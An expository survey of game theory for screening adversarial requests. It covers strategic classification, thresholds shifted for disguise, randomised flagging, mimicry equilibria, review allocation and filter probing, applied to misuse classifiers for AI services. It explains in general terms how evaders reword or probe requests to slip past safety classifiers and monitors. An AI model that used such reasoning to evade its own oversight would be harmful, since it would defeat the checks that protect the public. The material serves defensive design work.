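Which order is realistic depends on how quickly each side can change. A company that updates its classifier every few months has in effect committed to it between updates, whether or not it planned for the reaction. Planning for the reaction also means not relaxing the threshold, even though staff who reviewed the blocked requests between 0.5 and 0.7 would find no misuse and might reasonably conclude that the threshold was too strict.

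### When another change pays neither side

The evader can also move first. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton asked whether the arms race between spammers and filters has to go on forever. In their game, the evader chooses one disguise for all malicious items, and the screener observes the result and builds the classifier with the lowest expected cost of errors. The evader earns a fixed profit for each item that passes, minus an amount proportional to how much the disguise changes it.

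The evader picks the disguise that will earn the most once the screener has responded to it. A best disguise exists if the set of possible disguises is compact (roughly, bounded and including its own edges) and the evader's profit varies continuously over it. The paper states a theorem, without proof, that neither side changes in later rounds. A stricter classifier would add too many false alarms for the extra misuse it caught, and a heavier disguise would get more items through but make each one worth less.

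Kantarcioglu and colleagues simulated this game with six normally distributed features. The table shows the evader's average profit per malicious item, on a scale where an undisguised item that passes earns 1.

| Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | No disguise used | Free disguise | Moderate cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.843 | 0.316 | 0.313 |
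| 10 | 0.610 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.623 |

Evaders profit much more when disguises are free, but even a moderate cost removes almost all of that advantage. A stable outcome can still be bad for the screener. When a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss, 61% of malicious items pass undisguised. The numbers come from a search algorithm that considered only linear changes to the features within a limited range, so it may have missed a more profitable disguise.

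The stability depends on the evader expecting the screener to respond to every change. An evader who cares only about this week can still benefit from attacking the current classifier if the next version is a month away.

The simulations support one practical recommendation, which is to choose features by how well they work after the evader has adapted. Kantarcioglu and colleagues give the example of email, where checking the sender's internet address and blocking the port that home computers used for sending mail reduced the proportion of spam in 2005. Both measures relied on features that are hard for spammers to change, unlike the words in a message.

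### The general result on strategic classification

The shifted threshold is a special case of a result in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). That paper started a line of research on people who alter what a classifier sees to get a better decision. Its opening example is a school that admits students according to the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school until parents learn about the rule and fill their attics with unread books.

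In the game, the screener publishes a classifier, and each person then decides whether to change their features. Rejection is worth −1 and acceptance 1, so a person gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and will do so if changing their features loses them less than that. The screener wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything. Hardt and colleagues make publication part of the design, arguing that secrecy is a weak defence because details leak and outsiders can often infer a classifier from its decisions.

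The main result holds for separable costs, where moving from x to y costs

max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Here c₂(y) is the value of the position a person moves to, and c₁(x) is the value of the one they start from. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The suspicion score in the earlier example also has a separable cost, because the cost of a disguise depends only on how far the score has to fall.

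For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that the screener needs only a single threshold on the cost scale, shifted by the full value of acceptance. Their algorithm derives a candidate threshold from each case in a labeled sample, counts the errors each would produce after everyone has responded to it, and keeps the one with the fewest. With enough cases, its accuracy comes as close as desired to the best possible. It works even if the true boundary between the two groups is too complicated to learn efficiently, because the changes people can make at little or no cost erase the finer distinctions.

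The problem is much harder with other cost structures. If the cost is an ordinary distance between items, each malicious request has its own set of low-cost disguises among the harmless requests. Allowing one harmless request then lets in every malicious one nearby, so the screener has to work out which combination of harmless requests to allow. Getting close to the best combination is NP-hard, even for a screener who already knows the correct label of every item. In an intermediate case, evaders have k ways to disguise a request, each with a separable cost, and use the one with the lowest cost. The algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

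The form of the cost also affects how far the threshold has to move. Hardt and colleagues note that Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game focuses on costs that grow with the square of the distance, which are not separable. If lowering a score by d costs kd², the reach is √(g/k) instead of g/c. Doubling g then extends a reach of 0.2 to about 0.28 instead of 0.4, so the threshold falls to 0.42 instead of 0.3.

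To test the method, Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to changing 15 features, such as a high cost for removing a web link and a low cost for adding words. They then calculated how spammers would respond to their strategic classifier and to a support vector machine, a standard method that here separated the groups with a flat boundary. The strategic classifier was more accurate even when there was only a little gaming. It remained more accurate when the cost weights it used pointed about 23 degrees away from the true ones and the true costs included a term it ignored. No actual spammers responded to either classifier, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in the cost estimates but provides little evidence about whether spammers behave as the model assumes.

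The model also assumes that honest people respond as readily as everyone else. If the honest users in the earlier example could lower their scores by 0.2 too, the 790 between 0.5 and 0.7 would do so and pass. The threshold of 0.5 would then stop 80 malicious requests and block only 200 honest ones, exactly as a threshold of 0.7 does when nobody uses disguises. In general, if evaders can lower their scores by e and honest users by h, a threshold can separate the groups when

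m − b > e − h.

If both sides have the same reach, any gap between their undisguised scores is enough. An honest user has a smaller h if they don't know why a request was blocked or have less to gain from trying again, and the screener then needs a wider gap.

### The burden on honest users

Even if all 790 honest users manage to pass, they have to go to some trouble that they would have avoided under the higher threshold. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. It is the average, over the people who deserve acceptance, of the least that each would have to spend to get it:

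B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts | x deserves acceptance]

In the example, suppose that lowering a score also costs honest users 5 per unit and that their scores are spread evenly within each band. With the threshold at 0.7, the 180 users in the lower affected band must reduce their scores by 0.1 on average and the 20 in the top band by 0.25, for a total cost of 115. With the threshold at 0.5, users in the three affected bands must reduce their scores by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45 on average, for a total cost of 710. The social burden, which is the total cost divided by all 9,900 honest users, is 0.012 at the higher threshold and six times as much, 0.072, at the lower one.

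Milli and colleagues conclude that protecting a classifier against gaming trades off the institution's accuracy against the effect on individuals. They prefer to measure that effect as a burden, not by people's actual payoffs, because the burden measure does not assume that anyone responds optimally. The burden is the same whether an honest user rewrites the request or never thinks to.

The measure can overstate the loss to users who would rather give up. An honest user with a score of 0.95 would have to spend 2.25 to get below 0.5, which is not worthwhile if the answer is worth only 1. Capping each user's loss at 1 makes the two totals 110 and 595, so the burden still rises more than fivefold. For an AI service, the band between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to the safety margin that Anthropic sets for Claude Fable 5.

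### Gaming a score and changing behaviour

The discussion so far has covered only users changing how they appear, but they can also change what they do. Rewording a request for an exploit is gaming the score, whereas giving up on an attack is a change the screener wants. The distinction also applies to honest users. A security tester does something useful by obtaining a client's written authorisation, but only loses time by spending an hour finding innocent-sounding words.

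Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, study rules that change behaviour itself. In the basic version, people either comply or do not, and the screener sees a noisy signal of which they chose. If acceptance is worth r more than rejection, a person complies when the cost of doing so is at most

r × (acceptance rate of compliers − acceptance rate of non-compliers).

A classifier that cannot tell the two groups apart gives nobody a reason to comply, however strict it is.

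Penn and Patty assume that higher signals are always relatively more common among compliers, and prove that the best rule is then a single threshold. That rule may accept people below the threshold and reject those above it. Such a rule discourages compliance, which can help a screener who cares only about accuracy, because people are easy to classify when almost all of them behave the same way.

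In one numerical example, 16% of people would comply without any incentive. The best ordinary threshold raises compliance to 91% and classifies 85% of people correctly. The best reversed threshold classifies 87% correctly, mostly by rejecting everyone, but lowers compliance to 7%.

A reversed rule would be useless in the example with 10,000 requests, where the number of malicious users is fixed at 100. It would let through the most suspicious requests and block thousands of honest ones, without changing anyone's intentions. The result matters if the rule affects how many people attempt misuse, in which case it also depends on how the screener counts harm.

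Penn and Patty show that reversed thresholds are never optimal if two conditions hold. First, the screener must be at least as well off when the person complied as when they did not, whichever decision it makes. Second, it must not prefer the wrong decision for both groups. A screener that counts only misses and false alarms violates the first condition, because it treats blocking an honest user as harmful and blocking an attacker as harmless. Treating each caught attempt as at least as bad as a false alarm, as in the arms-control example, satisfies that condition.

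The second version of the model adds cheating, which is easier than compliance and produces a similar signal. For normally distributed signals and some related families, the best rule has at most two cut-offs. In one example, the best rule with one cut-off leads 35% of people to cheat and classifies 61% correctly. Rejecting only a middle band of signals, and accepting everyone above or below it, reduces cheating to 21% and raises accuracy to 62%. People with low signals now have a chance of acceptance without cheating, so fewer of them cheat. Penn and Patty verified that this rule beats every rule with one cut-off, but not that it is the best rule with two.

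The same idea applied to suspicion scores would mean letting the most blatant requests through so that fewer evaders disguise theirs. In the earlier example, that could admit all 50 malicious requests with scores of 0.9 or above. A one-point gain in accuracy might justify such a rule if all errors were equally bad, but the rule would be hard to justify if one miss is as bad as dozens of false alarms.

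### Declining to decide

A screener who is unsure about a request can also postpone the decision, for example by passing it to a human reviewer. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, add this option to accepting and rejecting in strategic classification. Their screener keeps a given classifier and chooses which cases to leave undecided, with a fixed penalty for each. Users benefit only if the screener accepts them. A screener who uses the option optimally never does worse than one without it, because they can still decide every case.

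In their worked example, users' true scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and those above 0 deserve acceptance. The classifier accepts everyone whose apparent score is at least 0, and users can raise their apparent scores by up to K. If K is below 2, all undeserving users with true scores between −K and 0 raise their apparent scores to 0 and are accepted, so the classifier misclassifies K/4 of all users.

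If the screener instead leaves every score between −K and K undecided, undeserving users can no longer raise their scores enough to be accepted, so they stay where they are. Deserving users between 0 and K move up to K and get accepted. The only loss comes from the undecided users between −K and 0. If K is 1 and an undecided case counts as 0.2 of an error, the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

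The comparison favors abstention because Alkarmi and colleagues hold the classifier fixed. If the screener raised the acceptance threshold from 0 to K, deserving users with scores between 0 and K would still move up to the threshold and undeserving users would still be unable to reach it, so the loss would be zero. In either case, everyone who still changes a score deserved acceptance from the start.

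Abstention has a clearer advantage when honest users do not adapt. In the example of 10,000 requests, the screener could block scores of 0.7 and above and send those between 0.5 and 0.7 to accurate reviewers. Getting below 0.5 is not worthwhile for evaders above 0.7, but the 15 evaders inside the band disguise their requests and avoid review. The reviewers therefore see 790 honest requests and approve them all. The screener stops 80 malicious requests, as with a threshold of 0.5, but blocks only 200 honest ones. This arrangement is better whenever reviewing an honest request is preferable to blocking it.

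Paying for reviews deters disguises, even though the reviewers never find any misuse. If the screener ended the reviews and let the whole band through, the 30 evaders between 0.7 and 0.9 would begin to use disguises. Routing uncertain requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, is a similar third action, except that the evader still gets whatever help the weaker model gives.

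Abstention works badly when disguise is very easy. In the example of Alkarmi and colleagues, once K exceeds about 2.8, a screener that loses little by abstaining makes undeserving users change their scores more, on average, than they would if it could not abstain. This is because some of them can still reach the acceptance region, which is now further away. Above K = 4, abstention no longer reduces the screener's loss.

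### Costs the screener does not know

A screener needs to know the reach, g/c, to set the shifted threshold, but can only estimate it. Suppose there are equal numbers of honest users and evaders, with all honest users scoring just under 0.5 and all evaders between 0.70 and 0.71. A screener who believes the reach is 0.20 sets the threshold at 0.5 and expects no errors. If the reach is actually 0.21, every evader gets through and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

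Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld (2024) prove in *One-Shot Strategic Classification under Unknown Costs* that a small error about users' costs can, in the worst case, ruin accuracy in this way. The example requires all the evaders to be right at the edge of their reach. If the 30 evaders between 0.7 and 0.9 in the earlier counts are spread evenly, the same error lets through only one or two more of them. This helps explain how the classifier of Hardt and colleagues could tolerate much larger errors on the Apontador data.

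One response is to choose the rule that does best under the worst plausible value of c. If the screener knows only that c lies between 4 and 6, with g still equal to 1, the reach could be from 0.17 to 0.25. Stopping everyone above 0.7 then requires a threshold of 0.45. The screener now also blocks honest users between 0.45 and 0.5, only because it is uncertain about c.

The rule can also change costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) uses university admissions as an example. When colleges made standardised tests optional, demand for test preparation fell and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A strict misuse classifier might similarly create a market for ready-made disguises. If that market lowered c from 5 to 4, a threshold of 0.5 would no longer be low enough in the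 next period.

Their screener chooses a rule in each of two rounds. It knows the costs in the first round but only a range of possible costs for the second, and that range depends on the first rule. It chooses the first rule to minimise the loss in the first round plus the worst possible loss in the second, given that it can choose a new rule once it learns the new costs.

Alhanouti and colleagues tested an approximate version on simulated applicants, using real statistics on test scores and activities. They compared it with a classifier that ignores how the rule in one round affects costs in the next. The table gives totals over both rounds, with 100 applicants in each.

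| | Ignores the effect | Anticipates the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 49.66 | 34.23 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulate | 41.10 | 15.74 |
| Qualified applicants who manipulate | 10.96 | 23.70 |

The forward-looking classifier made slightly more errors in the first round, 26.80 compared with 25.92. In the second it made far fewer, 7.43 compared with 23.74, because its first rule had made manipulation harder. This improvement depends on how rules affect the difficulty of later manipulation, which the researchers specified rather than measured.

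Qualified applicants bore part of the burden of the improvement. More than twice as many of them altered their applications, almost all in the first round, to get a decision they already deserved.

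## Randomised detection and mimicry in equilibrium

Evaders who know a fixed threshold also know exactly which requests will escape flagging. A screener can remove that certainty by flagging some kinds of request only part of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Lemonia Dritsoula, Patrick Loiseau and John Musacchio, works out how often to flag each kind when evaders choose their requests in response. Evaders in this game disguise themselves by choosing a less conspicuous kind of request from those that already exist. That choice reduces their reward, and the game adds no separate penalty for disguise.

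### The payoffs

Each user is an evader with probability p, the base rate, and otherwise a normal user. Normal users ignore the screener and send a request of kind v with probability P(v). Evaders send whichever kind earns them the most. A request of kind v has a reward of R(v), and an evader whom the screener flags also pays the detection penalty c_d. If π(v) is the probability that the screener flags kind v, the average payoffs per evader are:

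Evader: R(v) − c_d × π(v)

Screener: −[R(v) − c_d × π(v)] − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (share of normal users flagged)

Here c_fa is the cost of a false alarm, and (1 − p)/p is the number of normal users per evader. The screener loses whatever the evader gains, so the evader's penalty is a gain for the screener. Dritsoula and colleagues interpret this gain as the future harm that detection prevents. Evaders keep R(v) even when the screener flags them, as they would if a service discovered the misuse only after answering.

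### Why a fixed rule does not last

Suppose there are three kinds of request, worth 1, 2 and 3 to an evader. Of the normal users, 90% send requests worth 1, 8% worth 2 and 2% worth 3. The base rate is 10%, so there are nine normal users for each evader. A false alarm carries a loss of 1, and the detection penalty is 4.

If the screener flags nothing, all evaders send requests worth 3. The screener then does better by flagging those, because this gains 4 per evader and loses only 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 to false alarms. Evaders then switch to requests worth 2. If the screener flags those instead, evaders switch back. If it flags both kinds, evaders settle for requests worth 1 and every flag is a false alarm, so the screener does better to stop flagging, and the cycle starts again.

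A screener can end the cycle by committing to a fixed rule, but still incurs losses. The best of the eight possible fixed rules flags everything worth 2 or more. Evaders then take 1, and false alarms add 9 × 0.10 = 0.90, for a total loss of 1.90 per evader.

### Thresholds on reward

With many kinds of request, the number of possible rules becomes unmanageable, as it did in the spam game. The first theorem of Dritsoula and colleagues reduces the number of rules to one more than the number of kinds. It shows that every equilibrium has a counterpart with the same evader behaviour and payoffs in which the screener uses only thresholds on reward. A threshold rule flags every request worth at least some amount t to an evader, however suspicious or innocent the request looks.

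The proof has three steps. First, payoffs depend only on how often the screener flags each kind of request, not on which rules produce those frequencies. Second, in equilibrium the screener never flags a more rewarding kind of request less often than a less rewarding one. If it did, no evader would choose the less rewarding kind, and flagging it would produce only false alarms. Third, the screener can produce any frequencies that fit this pattern by drawing a threshold at random. The argument needs a small adjustment for requests that no normal user sends, because flagging those produces no false alarms.

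### Why evaders copy normal users

The second theorem describes the equilibrium itself. Evaders will use several kinds of request only if all of them have the same payoff u. This means that R(v) − c_d × π(v) = u, so

π(v) = (R(v) − u)/c_d

The detection probability rises linearly with the reward, with slope 1/c_d, because the screener uses each threshold with a probability equal to the step in reward divided by c_d.

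The screener must likewise be indifferent about any kind of request that it flags only sometimes. Let α(v) be the share of evaders who send kind v. Flagging it gains c_d × α(v) and costs ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × P(v) in false alarms. These are equal when

α(v) = ((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × P(v)

Where detection is uncertain, evaders mimic normal users by choosing each kind of behaviour in proportion to how often normal users choose it. This proportionality can fail for the least and most rewarding kinds that evaders use, because the evaders' shares must add up to 1 and the screener may always or never flag one of those kinds.

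Because evaders mimic legitimate users, they send the same share, c_fa/(c_fa + c_d), of every kind of request that the screener flags only some of the time. The kind of such a request therefore doesn't indicate whether it is malicious. The screener still flags the kinds that are more rewarding to evaders more often, because evaders would otherwise switch to them.

### Checking the example

In the example, the constant is 9 × 1/4 = 2.25. The last two columns give the screener's gain and loss per evader if it always flagged that kind of request.

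| Reward | Normal users | Evaders | Detection probability | Evader's payoff | Gain from flagging | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0 | 1 | 3.10 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.180 | 0.25 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.50 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Evaders earn 1 from every kind of request, so they have no reason to switch. The screener gains as much as it loses by flagging requests worth 2 or 3, so it is indifferent to how often it flags them. It would lose more than it gained by flagging requests worth 1, so it never does. It sets the threshold at 2 a quarter of the time and at 3 another quarter, and flags nothing the rest of the time.

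Out of 10,000 users, the screener flags about 68 of the 1,000 evaders (7%) and 270 of the 9,000 normal users, so four in five flags are false alarms. Without the screener, evaders would take 3 each instead of an average of 1.27. Most of the benefit comes from evaders who settle for less and are never caught. Anyone who judged the screener only by its flags would miss this benefit and would probably switch it off.

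Randomising lowers the screener's loss per evader to 1.27, from 1.90 under the best fixed rule. Evaders get a net payoff of 1 under either policy, but randomising flags 270 normal users instead of 900.

Announcing the probabilities in advance makes no difference here, although it reduced the screener's loss in the earlier inspection game. In this game the evader's best response is also the worst one for the screener, so the screener's equilibrium strategy is already the best one to commit to. This strategy also protects against evaders who do not optimise. In the example, the screener loses 1.27 per evader whichever requests they send.

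### Rare misuse and weak penalties

A screener does not need to know the base rate precisely. In the example, the detection probabilities are the same for any base rate from about 2.4% to 20%. Below that range, the screener stops flagging requests worth 2 and flags those worth 3 only a quarter of the time. Below about 0.5%, it flags nothing and evaders get the full payoff of 3. Similarly, Dritsoula and colleagues find that as the cost of a false alarm varies, the evader's payoff stays constant over a range of costs and then jumps.

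If the penalty c_d falls from 4 to 0.5, an evader who sends a request worth 3 nets 2.5 even if the screener always flags it. That is more than the 2 available from a request that always passes, so all evaders send requests worth 3. The screener always flags these requests, since it gains 0.5 per evader by doing so and loses 0.18. Neither side can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium without randomness. The screener now catches 100% of evaders instead of 7%, but their payoff is two and a half times as high.

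The equilibrium can also look strange at the highest access counts. In one of the researchers' examples, users can access a valuable server up to 100 times. Normal users do so about 20 times on average, and each access is worth 1 to an evader. With a detection penalty of 120 and the example's other values, the formulas imply that evaders copy normal users who access the server 23 times or more. The screener flags someone with 100 accesses only 64% of the time, although almost no normal user reaches that number. Almost no evader does either, so flagging more often would gain very little.

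Dritsoula and colleagues also tested what a screener gains from a second feature, the share of a user's connection attempts that fail. The screener's payoff improved most while evaders did not know about the feature. Most of the improvement disappeared once evaders adapted, but the screener still did better than with one feature.

### When blocking removes the reward

Dritsoula and colleagues give fake news and malicious apps as cases where the evader keeps the reward even when caught. An app's publisher may earn advertising money before the store removes the app. They admit that spam does not fit, because a message has no value to the spammer if the filter hides it. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, call the assumption that the evader keeps the reward "unreasonable in many applications such as bank fraud". AI services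 face both situations, since offline monitoring finds misuse after the evader has the answer, while a classifier that blocks the reply keeps the evader from getting it.

If blocking removes the reward, an evader receives R with probability 1 − π and loses c_d with probability π. In equilibrium,

(1 − π) × R − π × c_d = u, which gives π = (R − u)/(R + c_d)

The general formula of Roussillon and Loiseau reduces to this one. The detection probability still rises with the reward, but along a curve that flattens. Mimicry changes too. Catching an evader now saves the screener R + c_d, so the share of evaders who send kind v is

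α(v) = ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × P(v)/(R(v) + c_d)

Evaders are now rarer, relative to normal users, among the more rewarding requests. The table applies both versions to the example.

| | Reward kept, penalty 4 | Reward lost, penalty 4 | Reward kept, penalty 0.5 | Reward lost, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability, reward 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Detection probability, reward 3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.57 |
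| Evader's payoff | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Normal users flagged, of 9,000 | 270 | 171 | 180 | 391 |

When blocking removes the reward, a weak penalty no longer helps evaders. Even with no penalty, the screener can hold them to a payoff of 1 by blocking half of the requests worth 2 and two-thirds of those worth 3. It would then block 480 normal users, compared with 171 at a penalty of 4. In this version, a heavier penalty mainly lets the screener achieve the same deterrence with fewer false alarms. This holds only if a blocked evader cannot easily try again.

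Many cases lie between the two versions, such as a reroute to a weaker model or a reply that stops halfway. If a flagged evader keeps a share s of the reward, the same steps lead to

π = (R − u)/((1 − s) × R + c_d)

Setting s to 1 gives the original game, and setting it to 0 gives the version where blocking removes everything.

Roussillon and Loiseau applied their model to 284,807 card payments by European customers, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They replaced the real frauds with imaginary fraudsters who respond optimally, gain the amount of the payment if it goes through and lose nothing if the bank blocks it. The best policy flagged a €700 payment about 90% of the time when a false alarm cost the bank 0.6% of the payment, but only about 10% of the time when it cost 7.4%. With no penalty for blocked fraud, the formula becomes π = 1 − u/R, so fraudsters net on average about €70 in the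 first case and €630 in the second. The researchers offer this as an illustration, and it provides no evidence about how real fraudsters would react.

### Unequal penalties and several types of evader

The original game also assumes the same penalty for every kind of request. Dritsoula and colleagues mention tax audits as an exception, because the fine usually depends on the amount the taxpayer concealed. If the penalty varies, the evader's indifference condition becomes π(v) = (R(v) − u)/c_d(v), and the detection probability can fall as the reward rises. Suppose a service bans accounts for requests worth 2, which is a penalty of 2, but also reports users to the police for requests worth 3, which brings the penalty to 8. If u is 1, the screener flags half of the requests worth 2 but only a quarter of those worth 3.

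No combination of thresholds on reward can produce that pattern, so the first theorem fails. Roussillon and Loiseau set thresholds on the detection probability π(v) instead of on reward. The screener calculates π(v) for each kind of request, draws a number t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and flags every kind for which π(v) is at least t. This flags each kind with probability π(v), as intended.

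The model also allows several types of evader, who want different things and have different amounts to lose. The screener sets a maximum gain for each type and works out the detection probability needed to enforce it. For each kind of request, it then uses the highest of these probabilities. If a request needs a detection probability of 0.2 to deter amateurs and 0.5 to deter professionals, the screener flags it half the time. It flags honest users who send that request at the same rate, even if professionals are rare. The screener could also let rare professionals gain more, which would lower the detection probability they require below 0.5.

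This approach needs only one number for each type of evader, however many kinds of request there are. Roussillon and Loiseau show that a screener can estimate those numbers from a labeled sample without knowing the base rate or how normal users behave. The screener does need to know what each type of evader gains from each request in the sample and loses when caught. For AI misuse, those gains and losses are probably the hardest quantities to estimate.

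### When randomising helps

In practice, a screener may have only a few trained classifiers to choose from. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) studies a screener with two classifiers and an evader who learns about them from past decisions, then attacks one. The screener's best policy depends on the kind of attack.

In a targeted attack, the evader looks for one specific item that will pass. Suppose the screener has two classifiers. If the screener uses the one the evader prepared for, the attack always succeeds. If the screener uses the other, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is how often the two classifiers disagree. The screener's best policy is to choose between them with equal probability for each item, which lowers the success rate from 1 to 1 − Δ/2. The probabilities should be equal even if one classifier is much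 more accurate than the other, because the evader would respond to any bias by preparing for the classifier used more often.

Randomising between classifiers can bring little benefit. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of items, choosing between them by coin toss lowers the evader's success rate from 100% to 95%. The benefit is smaller for accurate classifiers, because two classifiers that are nearly always right also nearly always agree. An evader who finds a disguise that passes both will succeed whichever is chosen. Vorobeychik and Li do not recommend using bad classifiers for variety. They take the result as a sign that a model with only targeted attacks is too narrow.

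Indiscriminate attacks affect many items at once, without tailoring each one. Suppose such an attack spoils half of a screener's decisions with either of two classifiers, which get 5% and 10% of the remaining decisions wrong. Using only the better classifier gives a total error of 52.5%, while choosing between them by coin toss gives 53.75%. Randomising is usually pointless against indiscriminate attacks, unless it can lure the attacker towards a classifier that is harder to attack. Vorobeychik and Li place spam closer to indiscriminate attacks and individually tailored phishing closer to targeted ones.

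These results are compatible with those of Dritsoula and colleagues because the two models make different assumptions. In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the screener can flag any kind of request with any probability, and evaders face a penalty when caught. In Vorobeychik and Li's model, the screener can only switch between two fixed classifiers, and the evader faces no penalty for failing.

A similar condition applies in strategic classification. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that if users do not change their features, a randomised classifier is no more accurate than the best fixed one. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) prove that the best randomised classifier is never worse than the best fixed one, since a screener can always put all the probability on a single rule. It is strictly better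 under two conditions: the best fixed classifier must still make errors after people respond, and there must be at least two equally good ones that people cannot game with the same change. They think the second condition is plausible when the classifiers rely on different features, because fooling both then takes more effort.

The proof assumes that a classifier makes fewer errors when users have tried to game a different one. This makes sense for evaders, whose attempts then fail. It may not hold for honest users, who sometimes alter a request to get past a false alarm. If they adapt to the wrong classifier, errors increase.

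### Allocating limited review

So far, the harm from false alarms has limited how often the screener flags. Reviewers' time also limits human review. In Stackelberg security games, a defender with too few inspectors handles a similar shortage by committing to a random schedule.

Suppose an AI service has one review team and three subject areas, worth 3, 2 and 1 to an evader who escapes review and nothing to one who does not. If the team always reviews the most valuable area, evaders switch to the next one and get 2. The team does better by spending 60% of its days on the area worth 3 and 40% on the area worth 2. Evaders then expect 1.2 from either area (3 × 0.4 or 2 × 0.6). The third area needs no review because it is worth only 1. With a second team, the service would review the areas 82%, 73% and 45% of the time, and evaders would expect about 0.55 from each. The coverage probabilities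 follow the earlier formula (R − u)/(R + c_d) with c_d set to zero, but the available staff now determine u.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, a six-page conference paper by Cheol Woo Kim, Davin Choo and colleagues, proposes such games for three parts of AI oversight. Auditors would use them to check training data for tampering, evaluators to divide their time among subject areas before a release, and operators to decide which model handles which task. The paper recommends random audits because evaders can exploit any predictable pattern. It cautiously assumes that evaders know the full schedule, though real ones would know only part of it, because a policy that works against fully informed evaders should also work against less informed ones.

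The case for the proposal is based on experience in physical security. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals and Los Angeles airport have used security games to plan patrols, and the paper cites savings of more than $100 million for the US government. An airport has a limited list of places to guard, and their value changes slowly, but people bring an open-ended range of tasks to an AI model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs may shift quickly and that a screener would have to learn them while the system is running. Human reviewers and weaker models also make different kinds of errors, and there is no established way to represent both in one game. The paper contains no experiments, so whether the approach would improve on simpler rules for AI review is untested.

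Audit models seem closer to the review of AI traffic than security games are. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) distinguishes its audit model, in which the screener chooses a probability of auditing each report, from security games, where the cost of inspection does not depend on the number of attackers. A patrol protects a terminal however many attackers turn up, but a reviewer has to read conversations one at a time. In the earlier example with a penalty of 4, the screener would have to review about 340 of 10,000 users, most of them honest. The three-area example also understates how much of the reviewers' time popular subjects would take up. However, audit models can be harder to solve. Finding the leader's best commitment is computationally hard even with two followers.

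### Is random treatment fair?

A screener using a randomised rule may block one honest user and answer another who sent the same request. The blocked user can reasonably ask what they did wrong, and the screener can only point to the draw, whereas under a fixed rule it could point to something in the request. Mimicry makes the complaint stronger. In the example with a penalty of 4, evaders send one in five of the requests worth 2 and the same share of those worth 3, yet the screener is twice as likely to flag a user whose request is worth 3, in order to deter other people. Geary and Gouk, whose examples include bank loans and university admissions, acknowledge that existing regulations may limit the use of randomised classifiers in some areas.

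Geary and Gouk reply that fixed rules are unfair in other ways. A fixed classifier that can be gamed disadvantages people who are unwilling or unable to game it. Making the classifier strict enough that gaming is pointless means knowingly rejecting some people who deserve acceptance. Randomising between classifiers could discourage gaming without this loss of accuracy, and they suggest that regulators may need to reconsider rules that prevent randomisation.

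Another reply comes from the worked example. The best fixed rule always flags honest users who send requests worth 2 or 3, while the randomised rule flags them 25% and 50% of the time respectively. Before the draw, every honest user is at least as well off under the randomised rule, and evaders gain nothing from the change. But randomising is worse for the 720 honest users with requests worth 2 than a fixed rule that flags only requests worth 3, which would never flag them. That fixed rule would, however, let evaders net 2 instead of 1.

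A screener can also reduce the effect of the random draw by using it to choose whom to review instead of whom to refuse. An honest user then risks a delay and some loss of privacy, but the final decision depends on what the reviewer finds. If this halved the harm from a false alarm in the example, the detection probabilities would stay the same, and the share of evaders who send requests worth 2 or 3 would fall from 22.5% to about 11%.

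## What evaders learn by probing, and when they use it

In the spam game of Domingos and colleagues, the spammer has full knowledge of the filter. A real evader usually starts with a blocked message and a rough idea of why it was blocked, and learns more by sending variations to see which ones pass. Lowd and Meek turned this into a mathematical problem in 2005 by asking how many attempts an evader needs to find a disguise nearly as good as the best one.

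### What the evader may ask

The evader in their problem can submit any item to the classifier but learns only whether it passes. Each submission is a query. The evader starts with one item that passes, such as an ordinary email, and one that the classifier blocks.

Sending an item x instead of the ideal message costs the evader a(x). The lowest cost of any item that passes is the minimal adversarial cost, or MAC:

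MAC = min a(x) over all x that the classifier lets through

The evader succeeds by finding an item that passes and costs at most k times the minimal adversarial cost (MAC). Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers k-learnable if the evader can always succeed with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the description lengths of the classifier and the two starting items. The evader does not have to learn how the classifier treats every other item.

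Some classifiers make any such search impractical. Suppose a filter lets through only two of all possible messages, and the evader knows the one that is less useful to them. They can find the other only by guessing, and with 30 yes-or-no features there are over a billion candidates. But such a filter would also block almost all legitimate mail, so it would be useless for screening.

### Guarantees for linear classifiers

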